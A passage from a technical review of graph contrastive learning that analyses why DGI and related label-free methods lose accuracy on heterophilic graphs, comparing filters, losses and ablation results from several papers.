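| Neighbours | Real, $h=0.9$ | Real, $h=0.1$ | Real, $h=0.5$ | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With four neighbours, the pretext signal is strong under homophily, weak under strong heterophily and absent when neighbours are random. The full distributions give the same ranking as the mean squares. With $\sigma = 1$, the best possible discriminator using only this feature would be about 67% accurate at $h = 0.9$, 53% at $h = 0.1$ and 50% at $h = 0.5$. Between $h = 1/6$ and $h = 0.5$, the real mean square is slightly below the shuffled one. A discriminator can use that difference too, but at $h =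 1/3$, where it is largest, the best accuracy is only about 52%.

The weak signal at $h = 0.1$ comes partly from the encoder. Shuffling spreads a feature's strength evenly over all frequencies. Under strong heterophily, the real class feature has extra strength at high frequencies, which the GCN's averaging suppresses before they reach the discriminator. When each node has twenty neighbours, its own feature cancels much less of what they contribute, and the signal at $h = 0.1$ is nearly as strong as at $h = 0.9$. Having few neighbours is therefore as much of a problem for the pretext task as heterophily.

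A feature unrelated to the class can also produce a stronger signal than the class does. Suppose a node's neighbours share its class only 10% of the time but share some irrelevant trait, such as the style of a web page, 90% of the time. With four neighbours, the trait's mean square exceeds the shuffled value by 0.56, while the class feature's exceeds it by 0.05. By this measure, training would gain about eleven times as much from the trait. DGI's embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves room for both, so the class information need not disappear, although nothing in the loss ensures that it is kept.

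Real graphs also have hundreds of features, and a discriminator can add up many weak differences. The calculation therefore compares levels of homophily but does not predict how well DGI would do on a particular graph.

### Graph convolution as a source of positive pairs

Most other contrastive methods work with pairs of nodes. A common choice is the InfoNCE loss, which GRACE, for example, applies to two altered copies of the graph, made by dropping edges and masking features. For the embedding $z_v$ of node $v$ in one copy and $z_v^+$ in the other, the loss is

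$$\ell(z_v, z_v^+) = -\frac{s(z_v, z_v^+)}{\tau} + \log\sum_u \exp\!\left(\frac{s(z_v, z_u^+)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to similarity. The first term, called alignment, pulls together the two embeddings of the same node, a positive pair. The second, called uniformity, pushes the embeddings of different nodes apart.

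Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture Matters*, show that graph convolution already does some of the work of the alignment term. Their theorem treats neighbours as positive pairs. Let $\hat A$ be the GCN's normalised adjacency matrix, $c$ the sum of its entries and $h_x$ the vector of node $x$, a row of $H$. If the positive pairs are edges drawn in proportion to $\hat A$, the alignment loss with a penalty on the length of the vectors is

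$$\mathcal{L}(H) = -\frac{1}{c}\sum_{x,y}\hat A_{xy}\,h_x\cdot h_y + \frac{1}{c}\lVert H\rVert^2.$$

One step of gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ turns $H$ into

$$\left(1-\frac{2\alpha}{c}\right)H + \frac{2\alpha}{c}\,\hat A H.$$

For $\alpha = c/2$ this is $\hat A H$, the mixing step of a GCN layer. Each layer therefore moves the vectors as if every pair of neighbours were a positive pair, whatever loss trains the weights. On a heterophilic graph, most of those pairs join nodes of different classes.

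The theorem holds only with the length penalty, which appears in the proof but not in the statement, because convolution also shrinks the vectors, and this can reduce the similarity of neighbours as measured by inner products. With the penalty included, $\mathcal{L}$ is, up to the factor $1/c$, the measure of roughness along edges from the previous section, summed over features and computed with self-connections, and a GCN layer lowers it.

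Guo and colleagues tested the idea by removing one term of the loss at a time. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a linear probe on GRACE embeddings. Chameleon and Squirrel are the original versions, which contain duplicate pages.

| Training | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 84.7 | 73.5 | 85.8 | 48.1 | 33.6 |
| No alignment | 82.7 | 73.5 | 85.3 | 43.0 | 30.5 |
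| No uniformity | 29.9 | 20.4 | 39.6 | 20.6 | 19.6 |
| No training | 69.1 | 60.6 | 80.7 | 32.2 | 25.3 |

Without the alignment term, accuracy fell by at most two points on the citation graphs. The same change lowered the accuracy of a contrastive method for images from 83.5% to 27.5%, about the level of an untrained network. When an MLP replaced the GCN, which removed convolution, dropping the alignment term lowered accuracy on Cora from 67.7% to 56.1%. Convolution therefore seems to replace the missing term. Without the uniformity term, training made nearly all embeddings the same.

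Removing alignment lowered the score by 5.2 points on Chameleon and 3.2 on Squirrel, and two similar methods also lost more on these graphs than on most of the citation graphs. This would be expected if convolution replaces alignment well only where neighbours share a class. But these are only two graphs, both with the duplicate problem, and scores vary by around two points between runs.

DGI is an exception. Guo and colleagues trained it on each half of the loss separately. Accuracy on Cora was 66.8% with only the shuffled nodes' half and 67.4% with only the real nodes' half, against 83.4% with the full loss and 69.8% without training. Moving all embeddings in one direction can satisfy either half, so neither half alone trains the encoder to separate real neighbourhoods from shuffled ones. The theorem describes what DGI's encoder does to neighbours, but DGI's training helps because it contrasts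 the real graph with the shuffled one.

Shan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Positive Samples in Graph Contrastive Learning*, argue that this built-in similarity also leaves the alignment term with little to teach. Convolution makes positive pairs similar before any training, so a high similarity score no longer shows that the encoder has learned anything. They measure what a score reveals by the mutual information between the score and whether a pair is positive or random. For each feature $m$ they prove

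$$I(S; R_m) \le C\,\mathcal{E}_m,$$

where $S$ marks a pair as positive or random, $R_m$ is the feature's contribution to the score, and $\mathcal{E}_m$ is the sum of its squared differences across edges. Smooth features have a small $\mathcal{E}_m$ and therefore, they conclude, contribute little. Their method applies convolution only to the rough features and passes the smooth ones through an MLP.

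The bound is weaker than it looks on homophilic graphs because the constant $C$ contains one over the spectral gap. If the graph consists of loosely connected clusters, the gap is close to zero and $C$ is huge. The bound therefore allows a feature that marks the clusters to distinguish neighbours from random pairs very well, even though the feature is very smooth. A large $\mathcal{E}_m$ doesn't guarantee that a feature is informative, since the theorem gives only an upper limit.

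### What two altered copies have in common

Methods such as GRACE are also said to retain mostly low-frequency information. The alignment term rewards whatever stays the same in both copies of the graph. If dropping edges and masking features disturbs rough patterns more than smooth ones, the copies share the smooth patterns, and training concentrates on them. That suits a citation graph, but on a heterophilic graph the embeddings may have to keep the differences between neighbours.

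Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentation-Free Graph Contrastive Learning with Performance Guarantee*, dropped 20% of the edges in Cora, CiteSeer, Chameleon and Squirrel, split the graph Laplacian into frequency bands and measured how much each band changed. The low bands changed least. However, the Laplacian multiplies each pattern by its eigenvalue, which is small for smooth patterns. Absolute changes in the low bands would therefore be small even if dropping edges disturbed all patterns equally.

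Their second measurement is even weaker. After masking 30% of the features, they report a change of exactly 0 in the low-frequency part of the features on all four graphs, and changes between 5.6 and 15.8 in the high-frequency part. Masking a feature for every node sets all of its graph frequencies to zero, both low and high, so a change of exactly 0 is implausible. Their formula splits the transformed feature matrix by column, but the columns correspond to features and the rows to graph frequencies, so the figures probably don't measure changes in graph frequencies. In their later single-pass paper, Wang and colleagues say it is unknown how effective two-copy designs are on heterophilic graphs.

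In *Revisiting Graph Contrastive Learning from the Perspective of Graph Spectrum*, Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a one-layer GCN to make its embeddings of a real graph agree with its embeddings of an artificial graph built from selected frequency patterns. On Cora, CiteSeer and two social networks, accuracy was highest when the artificial graph contained the smoothest patterns, and it generally rose as they added more of the roughest patterns.

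The second result is consistent with the first because every included pattern in the artificial graph had the same strength, 1, whereas in the real graph the strength $1-\lambda$ falls from 1 for the smoothest patterns towards −1 for the roughest. The strengths in the two graphs were therefore similar for smooth patterns and very different for rough ones. From this, Liu and colleagues derive a rule that two copies should differ more in their high frequencies than in their low ones.

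They also offer a theorem. They write InfoNCE so that larger values are better, and show that it is at most

$$\frac{1+N}{2}\sum_i \theta_i\left[2-(\lambda_i-\gamma_i)^2\right],$$

where $\lambda_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are the strengths of pattern $i$ in the two graphs and $\theta_i$ is the weight that the encoder gives it. The sum is larger if the encoder puts more weight on patterns whose strengths match. But this is an upper limit, and training that raises a quantity need not raise its upper limit, so the theorem suggests a preference for shared patterns without proving it. The proof also leaves out the activation function.

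In a comparison of nine common ways of altering the Cora graph, the three that best fitted the rule also gave the highest accuracies, between 46% and 58%. Randomly dropping nodes or edges, or sampling subgraphs, gave between 30% and 42%. All nine scores are below the 69% reported for DGI's untrained encoder in 2018, although the settings differ. The experiment supports using the rule to compare alterations, but it is weak evidence about what well-tuned contrastive methods learn.

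Another experiment suggests that a method's good results don't show that it needs the particular frequencies it was designed around. PolyGCL is a label-free method that learns one low-pass and one high-pass filter. *LOHA* (Zou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with one filter that initially passes the middle frequencies and one that initially blocks them. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points on the three citation graphs. On the university graphs, it rose by 0.9 points on Cornell and 2.2 on Wisconsin and fell by 1.2 on Texas, all within the variation between runs. The filters remained trainable, however, so they may have changed shape during training.

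This argument does not apply directly to DGI, which does not train the embeddings of two copies of a graph to agree. The smoothness of DGI's embeddings comes from its GCN encoder and from training it to distinguish real neighbourhoods from shuffled ones.

### When the loss chooses the frequencies

If contrastive training simply favoured low frequencies, a model that could choose between frequencies should choose low ones. Li and colleagues found that it leans the other way. Their network computes two embeddings for each node $v$, $z_{L,v}$ with a learned low-pass filter and $z_{H,v}$ with a learned high-pass filter, and mixes them:

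$$z_v = m_v\,z_{L,v} + (1-m_v)\,z_{H,v}.$$

The simple version, which they call global fusion, uses one learned weight for all nodes. The other uses a gate (a small MLP) to calculate a weight $m_v$ between 0 and 1 for each node from its two embeddings. The gate could learn to give every node the same weight, so it should do at least as well as global fusion. They trained both with InfoNCE on copies of the graph with dropped edges and masked features, using one fixed data split and ten random starts.

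The gate did worse on all five homophilic graphs, by 0.4 to 1.5 points, and better on all three heterophilic ones, by 0.4 to 1.0. Its accuracy also varied about three times as much between random starts.

To find out what the weights should have been, the researchers froze the two embeddings, tried eleven weights from 0 to 1, and trained a linear probe for each. A node's best weight was the one that gave its true class the highest probability. They took the median over the ten runs and left out nodes that the probe misclassified at every weight. They also found the weight that minimised each node's contrastive loss. The table gives averages over nodes, and a higher weight puts more emphasis on low frequencies.

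| Graph | Gate's weight | Best for the labels | Best for the contrastive loss | Gap between labels and gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.519 | 0.731 | 0.497 | 0.212 |
| CiteSeer | 0.512 | 0.674 | 0.472 | 0.162 |
| PubMed | 0.574 | 0.786 | 0.554 | 0.212 |
| Chameleon | 0.302 | 0.337 | 0.315 | 0.035 |
| Squirrel | 0.332 | 0.378 | 0.311 | 0.046 |
| Actor | 0.395 | 0.401 | 0.377 | 0.006 |

The gate learns weights close to those that minimise the contrastive loss, and these suit the labels only where the two objectives agree. On all six graphs, the gate's average weight is within 0.04 of the contrastive loss's optimum. On the citation graphs, its weight is 0.16 to 0.21 too low for the labels, so it puts too much emphasis on high frequencies. On the heterophilic graphs, the gap is at most 0.05, because the best weights for the labels also emphasise high frequencies there. Across individual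 nodes, the gate's weights have a rank correlation of 0.54 to 0.67 with the weights that minimise the contrastive loss, but only 0.14 to 0.37 with those that suit the labels.

When Li and colleagues used the labels, including those of the test nodes, to choose the best weight for each node, accuracy rose by only 0.4 to 2.9 points over the shared weight. They also tested artificial graphs with two groups of nodes, one of which had a fixed homophily of 0.2. As the other group became more homophilic, the possible gain grew to 5 points, while the learned gate fell to 2.2 points below the shared weight.

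### Uniformity as the cause of the bias

The bias towards high frequencies comes mainly from the uniformity term in the loss, which is lower when embeddings are spread apart. Low-pass filtering makes neighbours similar. On Cora, the average cosine similarity of connected nodes is 0.73 in the low-frequency embedding and 0.35 in the high-frequency one. Putting more weight on the high-frequency embedding therefore lowers the uniformity term, regardless of which frequencies best predict the labels.

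Li and colleagues tested this by training the gate on the alignment term plus $\beta$ times the uniformity term, while the rest of the network still trained on the full loss. On Cora, the gap between gate and labels grew steadily from 0.05 at $\beta = 0.1$ to 0.25 at $\beta = 2$. The gate beat the shared weight on Cora and PubMed at $\beta = 0.1$, but was 1.7 and 2.2 points worse at $\beta = 2$. Since they changed only the gate's training signal, this is good evidence that uniformity causes most of the bias.

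This also explains the earlier argument about two altered copies. Alignment favours stable features, which are often smooth, while uniformity favours spread-out features, which are often rough. A GCN encoder has no high-pass channel, so uniformity can affect it only through its weights. In a network with both channels, the uniformity term can shift the balance towards the high-pass one.

The bias also appears with losses other than InfoNCE. PolyGCL's original loss has no uniformity term but, like DGI's, pushes embeddings away from those of a corrupted graph. A gate added to PolyGCL had a bias of 0.19 on Cora and 0.18 on PubMed. This is the study's closest result to DGI, though DGI has neither a gate nor a high-pass channel. A bootstrap loss without negative examples reduced the bias to 29% of the InfoNCE value on Cora and 60% on PubMed, so uniformity is not the only source.

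The variation between random starts arises instead because a channel with a larger weight receives a larger training signal, improves more and then gets an even larger weight. On Cora, a gate's weights after ten epochs correlated at 0.92 with its final weights, but the final weights from different starts correlated at no more than 0.19. When Li and colleagues trained each channel with its own contrastive loss, so that the gate no longer affected how much a channel learned, the variance of the weights fell by 65% on Cora and 59% on Squirrel.

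Their method, AlignGate, combines the two remedies. Each channel trains on its own full contrastive loss, and the gate trains only to make the mixed embeddings of the two copies agree. Uniformity still keeps the channels from collapsing to one point but no longer affects the choice between them. With the fixed split, the results were:

| Graph | Shared weight | Ordinary gate | AlignGate | Ordinary gate's bias | AlignGate's bias |
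|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.6 | 87.3 | 89.3 | +0.212 | +0.019 |
| PubMed | 86.7 | 85.2 | 88.8 | +0.212 | +0.024 |
| Squirrel | 57.2 | 58.1 | 60.3 | +0.046 | −0.046 |

AlignGate had the highest average accuracy on all nine standard graphs tested, with gains of 1.2 to 5.1 points over the shared weight. The comparison with DGI is harder to use because the AlignGate paper reports DGI accuracies of 81.5% on Texas and 70.8% on Cornell, 23 and 25 points higher than those in the study by Zhao and colleagues. This gap is as large as most of the losses attributed to heterophily on these graphs, and different splits and tuning may explain much of it.

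The evidence is also limited for larger heterophilic graphs. The study includes arXiv-year but not Roman-Empire or Amazon-Ratings, and its versions of Chameleon and Squirrel still contain duplicate pages. When Li and colleagues added AlignGate to PolyGCL, it helped on Cora and PubMed but lowered accuracy on Squirrel from 56.9% to 56.5%. The ordinary gate reached 57.4% on Squirrel.

AlignGate's bias on Squirrel is negative, meaning that it puts slightly too much weight on low frequencies. One would expect this from a gate trained only on agreement between altered copies. AlignGate still replaces one label-free criterion with another, which happens to match the labels more closely on the citation graphs.

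## What methods built for heterophilic graphs show about the cause

Either the averaging in DGI's GCN encoder or its label-free loss could explain why DGI does worse on heterophilic graphs. Several newer methods change one or both, so their results are evidence about the cause. Most of them change the encoder and the loss together, however, so few of the results can separate the two explanations.

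### Replacing the filter in DGI

The most direct test changes only DGI's encoder. *PolyGCL* (Chen, Lei and Wei, 2024) replaced the GCN encoder with a polynomial filter in DGI, GRACE and CCA-SSG. CCA-SSG is a label-free method that makes the embeddings of two altered copies of the graph agree without using negative examples. The polynomial filter multiplies a pattern of frequency $\lambda$ by a factor $g(\lambda)$ that training can shape freely, so it could learn to keep the high frequencies on a heterophilic graph.

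With labels, the free filters beat the GCN on Cora and on the original Chameleon graph. When trained without labels, they were less accurate than the GCN under all three methods. DGI did worse when training could choose the filter's shape, so the GCN's fixed low-pass shape cannot be the whole problem. Chen and colleagues conclude that such a flexible filter needs more guidance than a label-free loss provides. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that a contrastive loss selects frequencies for reasons unrelated to the labels.

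PolyGCL, their own method, restricts the filters. Each training round shuffles the features among the nodes, as in DGI, and passes both the real and the shuffled features through a low-pass and a high-pass filter. The values of the two filters at $K+1$ fixed frequencies are

$$\gamma^L_i = \gamma_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{i}\gamma_j, \qquad \gamma^H_i = \sum_{j=0}^{i}\gamma_j.$$

The increments $\gamma_j$ cannot be negative, so the low-pass filter never rises with frequency and the high-pass filter never falls. An MLP shared by both channels turns the filtered features into embeddings $z^L$ and $z^H$. The final embedding is $\alpha z^L + \beta z^H$, with learned $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and its average over all nodes is the summary $g$. The loss to minimise is

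$$-\frac{1}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[\log D(z^L_i, g) + \log\bigl(1-D(\tilde z^L_i, g)\bigr) + \log D(z^H_i, g) + \log\bigl(1-D(\tilde z^H_i, g)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where a tilde marks shuffled features and $D$ is DGI's bilinear discriminator. This is DGI's binary cross-entropy applied once to each filter, so PolyGCL is the closest test of DGI with a different encoder.

PolyGCL's two filters are mirror images, since $\gamma^L_i + \gamma^H_i = 2\gamma_0$ at every frequency. If the shared MLP were linear, mixing the channels equally would return the original features without any filtering. PolyGCL can therefore come close to using no edge information.

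The other consequence is that the mix set by $\alpha$ and $\beta$ probably depends more on the course of training than on any optimum. These weights enter the loss only through $g$, and $g$ enters only through the product $Wg$. As in DGI, training can reach any such product from any nonzero $g$ by changing $W$, so once $W$ has adapted, the loss no longer depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Even so, when Chen and colleagues forced the two weights to add up to 1, the low-pass share rose with homophily on artificial graphs, as expected.

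The comparison by Zhao and colleagues lists both methods.

| Graph | DGI | PolyGCL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 55.2 | 76.1 | +20.9 |
| Texas | 58.5 | 72.2 | +13.6 |
| Roman-Empire | 63.7 | 73.0 | +9.3 |
| Actor | 28.3 | 34.4 | +6.1 |
| Arxiv-year | 39.3 | 43.1 | +3.8 |
| Cora | 82.3 | 82.7 | +0.4 |
| Chameleon (filtered) | 42.6 | 41.8 | −0.8 |
| Cornell | 45.3 | 43.8 | −1.5 |
| Squirrel (filtered) | 40.6 | 33.1 | −7.5 |

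PolyGCL's gains on Wisconsin, Texas and Actor may have little to do with high frequencies. A feature-only classifier does much better than DGI on these graphs, and PolyGCL can pass the raw features through. In the experiments of Zou and colleagues, PolyGCL scored about the same as an MLP trained with labels on the features alone, with 84.0% against 86.3% on Wisconsin, 87.9% against 87.0% on Texas and 41.8% against 40.2% on Actor. Use of the raw features would also explain why PolyGCL performed almost as well when Zou and colleagues replaced its two filters with filters for other frequency bands.

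On Roman-Empire, PolyGCL's 73.0% is well above the 65.6% of the feature-only embedding, so there it does get something from the edges.

### Artificial graphs

Chen and colleagues also tested PolyGCL on two-class contextual stochastic block models. A parameter $\phi$ runs from −1 for the most heterophilic graphs to 1 for the most homophilic, and at 0 the edges contain no class information. GRACE and CCA-SSG, like DGI, normally use GCN encoders.

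| Method | $\phi=-1$ | $-0.75$ | $-0.25$ | $0$ | $0.25$ | $0.75$ | $1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGI | 83.0 | 93.2 | 68.4 | 60.0 | 68.7 | 91.5 | 82.7 |
| GRACE | 98.7 | 97.6 | 68.7 | 56.9 | 66.7 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| CCA-SSG | 50.6 | 52.7 | 50.9 | 51.2 | 56.3 | 90.8 | 62.0 |
| PolyGCL | 98.8 | 94.2 | 75.4 | 66.5 | 69.4 | 98.1 | 99.3 |

DGI does as well on heterophilic graphs as on homophilic ones when the heterophily and homophily are equally strong. This matches the earlier calculation that strong heterophily between two classes mostly flips the sign of the class signal, which a linear probe can undo. PolyGCL beats DGI by an average of 7.2 points in the four heterophilic settings and 7.0 in the four homophilic ones, so in this model its filters improve on DGI generally rather than fix a problem specific to heterophily.

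The loss matters at least as much as the filter. GRACE has no high-pass filter, yet it matches PolyGCL at $\phi=-1$ and beats it by three points at $-0.75$. CCA-SSG does little better than guessing on all the heterophilic graphs, yet reaches 90.8% at $\phi = 0.75$. Real heterophilic graphs usually have more than two classes and less regular neighbourhoods than these synthetic graphs, so DGI's good scores here do not carry over to them.

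### Choosing which neighbours to average

If low-pass filtering itself were harmful on heterophilic graphs, a high-pass filter should do better. Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Graph Contrastive Learning under Heterophily via Graph Filters*, tested this with a loss like GRACE's. Their method, HLCL, sorts each node's edges by how similar the features of the two connected nodes are. It applies a low-pass filter to the edges between similar nodes and a high-pass filter to those between dissimilar ones, and trains one encoder on both.

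On Chameleon, a low-pass filter alone scored 35.4%, a high-pass filter alone 33.1% and HLCL 50.9%. On Squirrel, the scores were 36.2%, 33.1% and 42.9%. Replacing the low-pass filter with a high-pass one therefore did not help on these heterophilic graphs, and on Cora it lowered the score from 83.7% to 32.5%.

Yang and Mirzasoleiman then sorted the edges by the true labels instead of by feature similarity. Low-pass filtering over same-class edges raised accuracy from 35.4% to 53.7% on Chameleon and from 36.2% to 44.9% on Squirrel. Choosing the right neighbours helped far more than changing the filter. These gains are inflated, though, because the selected edges reveal the labels of the test nodes.

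It is also unclear which version of the two graphs they used. They list the node counts of the original graphs, but their scores for several supervised networks are identical to those Platonov and colleagues published for the filtered ones.

### Keeping the GCN and changing the loss

Three other methods leave the encoder alone and change what training asks of it. Each drops the idea that neighbours should have similar embeddings.

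SP-GCL, the single-pass method of Wang and colleagues, looks for positive pairs outside the edges. It encodes the graph once, finds for each node the few nodes anywhere in the graph whose embeddings are most similar to its own, and draws a positive partner $i^+$ from them. Random pairs $(j, k)$ serve as negatives. The loss is

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[z_i\cdot z_{i^+}\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(z_j\cdot z_k)^2\bigr],$$

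which pulls positive partners together and pushes random pairs towards right angles. The idea relies on the concentration theorem, under which nodes of one class should already lie close together after averaging. But the embeddings that select the partners still come from a GCN. If averaging has merged two classes, the nearest nodes will include both, and training will pull them closer still.

DSSL keeps neighbours as partners but lets them differ. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Self-supervised Learning for Non-Homophilous Graphs*, assume that every edge exists for one of $K$ hidden reasons. In a school network, for example, two people may be friends, colleagues or classmates. A small network estimates the probability of each reason $k$ from the embeddings of the two ends. Each reason has its own learned shift $g(k)$, and the model predicts a neighbour's embedding by adding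 the shift to the node's own. For node $i$ with embedding $v_i$ and neighbour embeddings $z_j$, the loss averages

$$\mathbb{E}_k\,\lVert v_i + \beta\,g(k) - z_j\rVert^2$$

over the neighbours, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the shift. A second term pulls each node towards one of $K$ cluster centres, and a third keeps the model from settling on a single reason too early. In a dating network, the shift could learn to turn a typical man's embedding into a typical woman's.

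GraphACL replaces the hidden reasons with one predictor. It encodes each node twice, with the encoder being trained and with a slowly updated copy of it. The predictor turns the node's embedding $v$ into a guess $p$ about its neighbours, and the copy provides the neighbour embeddings $u$ that $p$ should match. For one edge, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(p\cdot u/\tau)}{\exp(p\cdot u/\tau) + \sum_{v_-}\exp(v\cdot v_-/\tau)},$$

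where the sum over other nodes $v_-$ pushes embeddings apart. Two nodes with a common neighbour have to predict the same vector, so their own embeddings become similar. In the square labelled A, B, A, B, this pulls the two A corners together without pulling A towards B.

Xiao and colleagues compared all three methods with DGI using the same kind of GCN encoder, so the differences come mainly from the losses and their tuning. The two filtered graphs and Amazon-Ratings below come from Zhao and colleagues. GraphACL ran out of memory on Amazon-Ratings.

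| Graph | DGI | SP-GCL | DSSL | GraphACL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-Empire | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.7 | 74.9 |
| Arxiv-year | 39.3 | 44.1 | 45.8 | 47.2 |
| Wisconsin | 55.2 | 60.1 | 62.3 | 69.2 |
| Texas | 58.5 | 59.8 | 62.1 | 71.1 |
| Cornell | 45.3 | 52.3 | 53.2 | 59.3 |
| Actor | 28.3 | 28.9 | 28.2 | 30.0 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 42.7 | 42.0 | 42.1 | – |
| Chameleon (filtered) | 42.6 | 44.5 | 37.7 | 38.6 |
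| Squirrel (filtered) | 40.6 | 40.1 | 41.0 | 35.5 |
| Cora | 82.3 | 83.2 | 83.5 | 84.2 |

Changing the loss, without adding a high-pass filter, raised accuracy by 7 to 11 points on Roman-Empire and by 5 to 8 on Arxiv-year. So part of DGI's deficit on these two graphs comes from its objective. The new losses did not help on Amazon-Ratings and hardly helped on Actor. This is plausible if they work by exploiting regular relationships between neighbours, since label informativeness is 0.11 on Roman-Empire and 0.04 on Amazon-Ratings. However, a comparison of two graphs is weak evidence.

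Actor shows the opposite pattern to Arxiv-year. The three new losses gained at most 1.7 points on Actor, while PolyGCL's different encoder gained 6 points. Actor's labels depend on each node's own text, and no loss can fully restore the information the GCN has lost by averaging that text with the neighbours' text.

### What GraphACL's ablation shows

Xiao and colleagues removed two parts of GraphACL, first separately and then together. The full method scored 59.3% on Cornell and 47.2% on Arxiv-year. Without the asymmetric design, which lets a node's embedding differ from the prediction of its neighbours, it scored 57.1% and 45.3%. Without the term that pushes embeddings apart, it scored 57.9% and 46.5%. Removing both lowered the scores to 42.0% and 42.7%.

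Removing GraphACL's asymmetric design lowered accuracy by only about two points, even though the loss then comes close to one that simply pulls neighbours together. This counts against the explanation that the asymmetric design is what makes GraphACL work under heterophily. The same change lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on Cora, a homophilic graph. Most of the benefit seems to come from having at least one safeguard against all embeddings becoming alike, and either part can provide it.

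The theory behind GraphACL is also weaker than it looks. Xiao and colleagues bound the classification error by

$$4M^2\bigl(4L\,\mathcal{L}_A + 1 - \hat h_2\bigr) + \text{const},$$

where $M$ is the number of classes, $\mathcal{L}_A$ the loss, $L$ a constant that limits how much the predictor distorts distances, and $\hat h_2$ the homophily between nodes two steps apart. With five classes, the factor in front is 100. The term in $\hat h_2$ alone then exceeds 1 unless more than 99% of two-step pairs share a class, and an error rate can never exceed 1 anyway.

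They also argue that two-step neighbours mostly share a class even when direct neighbours do not. Their statistics support this for many real graphs, but it isn't always true. In a ring labelled A, B, C, A, B, C, for example, the nodes two steps from an A are a B and a C.

### A new loss on PolyGCL's filters

LOHA makes the reverse experiment possible, since Zou and colleagues put its loss on PolyGCL's filters. The loss treats a node's low-pass and high-pass embeddings as opposites. With $z^f$ for the final embedding, which mixes the two, and $s(a,b)$ for the exponential of their cosine similarity divided by a temperature, the low-pass part is

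$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log\frac{s(z^f_i, z^l_i)}{\sum_{p\neq i}s(z^f_i, z^l_p) + s(z^l_i, z^h_i)}.$$

The low-pass part of LOHA's loss pulls a node's final embedding towards its own low-pass embedding $z^l_i$ and away from those of other nodes. The last term in the denominator pushes the node's low-pass and high-pass embeddings apart. The high-pass part works the same way. A third part pulls the final embedding towards a vector computed from how much the node's features differ from its neighbours', to keep the low-pass and high-pass embeddings from separating completely. LOHA needs no shuffled features or altered copies of the graph.

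Swapping the loss while keeping PolyGCL's filters gave these results, which come from random splits with 60% of the nodes for training:

| Graph | PolyGCL | PolyGCL with LOHA's loss | Full LOHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 84.0 | 91.1 | 95.9 |
| Cornell | 82.4 | 86.7 | 90.7 |
| Texas | 87.9 | 91.5 | 93.4 |
| Actor | 41.8 | 43.1 | 42.8 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 47.3 | 48.6 | 48.8 |
| Cora | 87.6 | 86.2 | 85.1 |

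The loss alone had a real but small effect on Amazon-Ratings, adding 1.3 points where the standard deviations are below 0.5. The larger gains were on the three university graphs, where seven points is a difference of three or four test pages. On Cora, LOHA's loss lowered accuracy, and LOHA's own filters lowered it a little more.

Removing the term that pushes the two embeddings apart hurt LOHA more than any other change Zou and colleagues tried. This supports their idea that the two channels should learn different things, but it does not show that the channels need to be low-pass and high-pass.

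### Adding a channel without edges

GCN-MLP, the 2025 model of Zhao and colleagues, is the simplest of these methods. A GCN computes one embedding $Z_s$ for each node from the features and edges, and an MLP computes another, $Z_f$, from the features alone. Training makes the two agree:

$$1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\bigl(Z_{s,i}, Z_{f,i}\bigr).$$

The final embedding is a weighted average of the two. There are no negative examples and no altered graphs.

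GCN-MLP scored highest in the comparison on Wisconsin (85.3%) and Roman-Empire (78.2%), but on Cora it reached 77.3%, five points below DGI. The ablation compares it with variants that use two encoders of the same kind.

| Graph | Two GCNs | Two MLPs | GCN and MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-Empire | 32.8 | 65.6 | 77.1 |
| Arxiv-year | 40.8 | 35.6 | 46.2 |
| Chameleon (filtered) | 38.5 | 42.1 | 46.0 |
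| Cora | 56.2 | 64.4 | 77.3 |

On Roman-Empire, the combination beats two MLPs by 11.5 points, so the information the GCN takes from the edges is useful once the model also keeps the node's own features. The supervised results for GCN-sep support the same conclusion.

The failure of two GCNs on Roman-Empire is weaker evidence about the cause, since they also do badly on Cora. A loss that rewards only agreement reaches its minimum if every node has the same embedding, and two similar encoders can probably reach that solution more easily than a GCN and an MLP can. GRACE collapsed in this way without its uniformity term. Zhao and colleagues added negative examples to GCN-MLP, which changed its accuracy on five graphs by less than one point, but they did not report the same test for two GCNs. That test would show whether the GCN pair fails because its embeddings collapse or because GCNs average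 over neighbours.

Zhao and colleagues explain their results in terms of noise. A node's features deviate from the average of its class, and its GCN embedding deviates for other reasons, such as an unusual mix of neighbours. When the two deviations are unrelated, averaging the two representations cancels part of them. Nothing cancels if the deviations point the same way, but if they have the same length and are at right angles, the deviation of an equal average is $1/\sqrt 2$, or about 71%, of that length.

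They argue that the deviations are less related on heterophilic graphs, which would explain the larger gains there. But the loss aligns each node's complete embeddings, including the deviations, so training works partly against the independence that this explanation depends on.

A test on individual nodes gives more convincing evidence that the mix of neighbours matters. It covered three homophilic citation graphs and scored only the test nodes whose neighbours all belong to other classes. GCN-MLP beat GraphACL on these nodes by 39.1% to 36.3% on Cora, 33.0% to 31.1% on CiteSeer and 54.1% to 43.4% on PubMed. When all test nodes were scored, GraphACL was ahead on all three graphs. An edge-free channel like the one in GCN-MLP thus helps the nodes that averaging over neighbours harms most.

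Another method in the same comparison, GraphECL, also trains a GNN and an MLP together but keeps only the MLP's output. It came second on Wisconsin, Texas, Cornell and Actor, with 79.4%, 76.0%, 69.2% and 35.8%, but scored only 45.1% on Roman-Empire. Leaving out the edges seems to be enough on the small web graphs and on Actor, but not on Roman-Empire.

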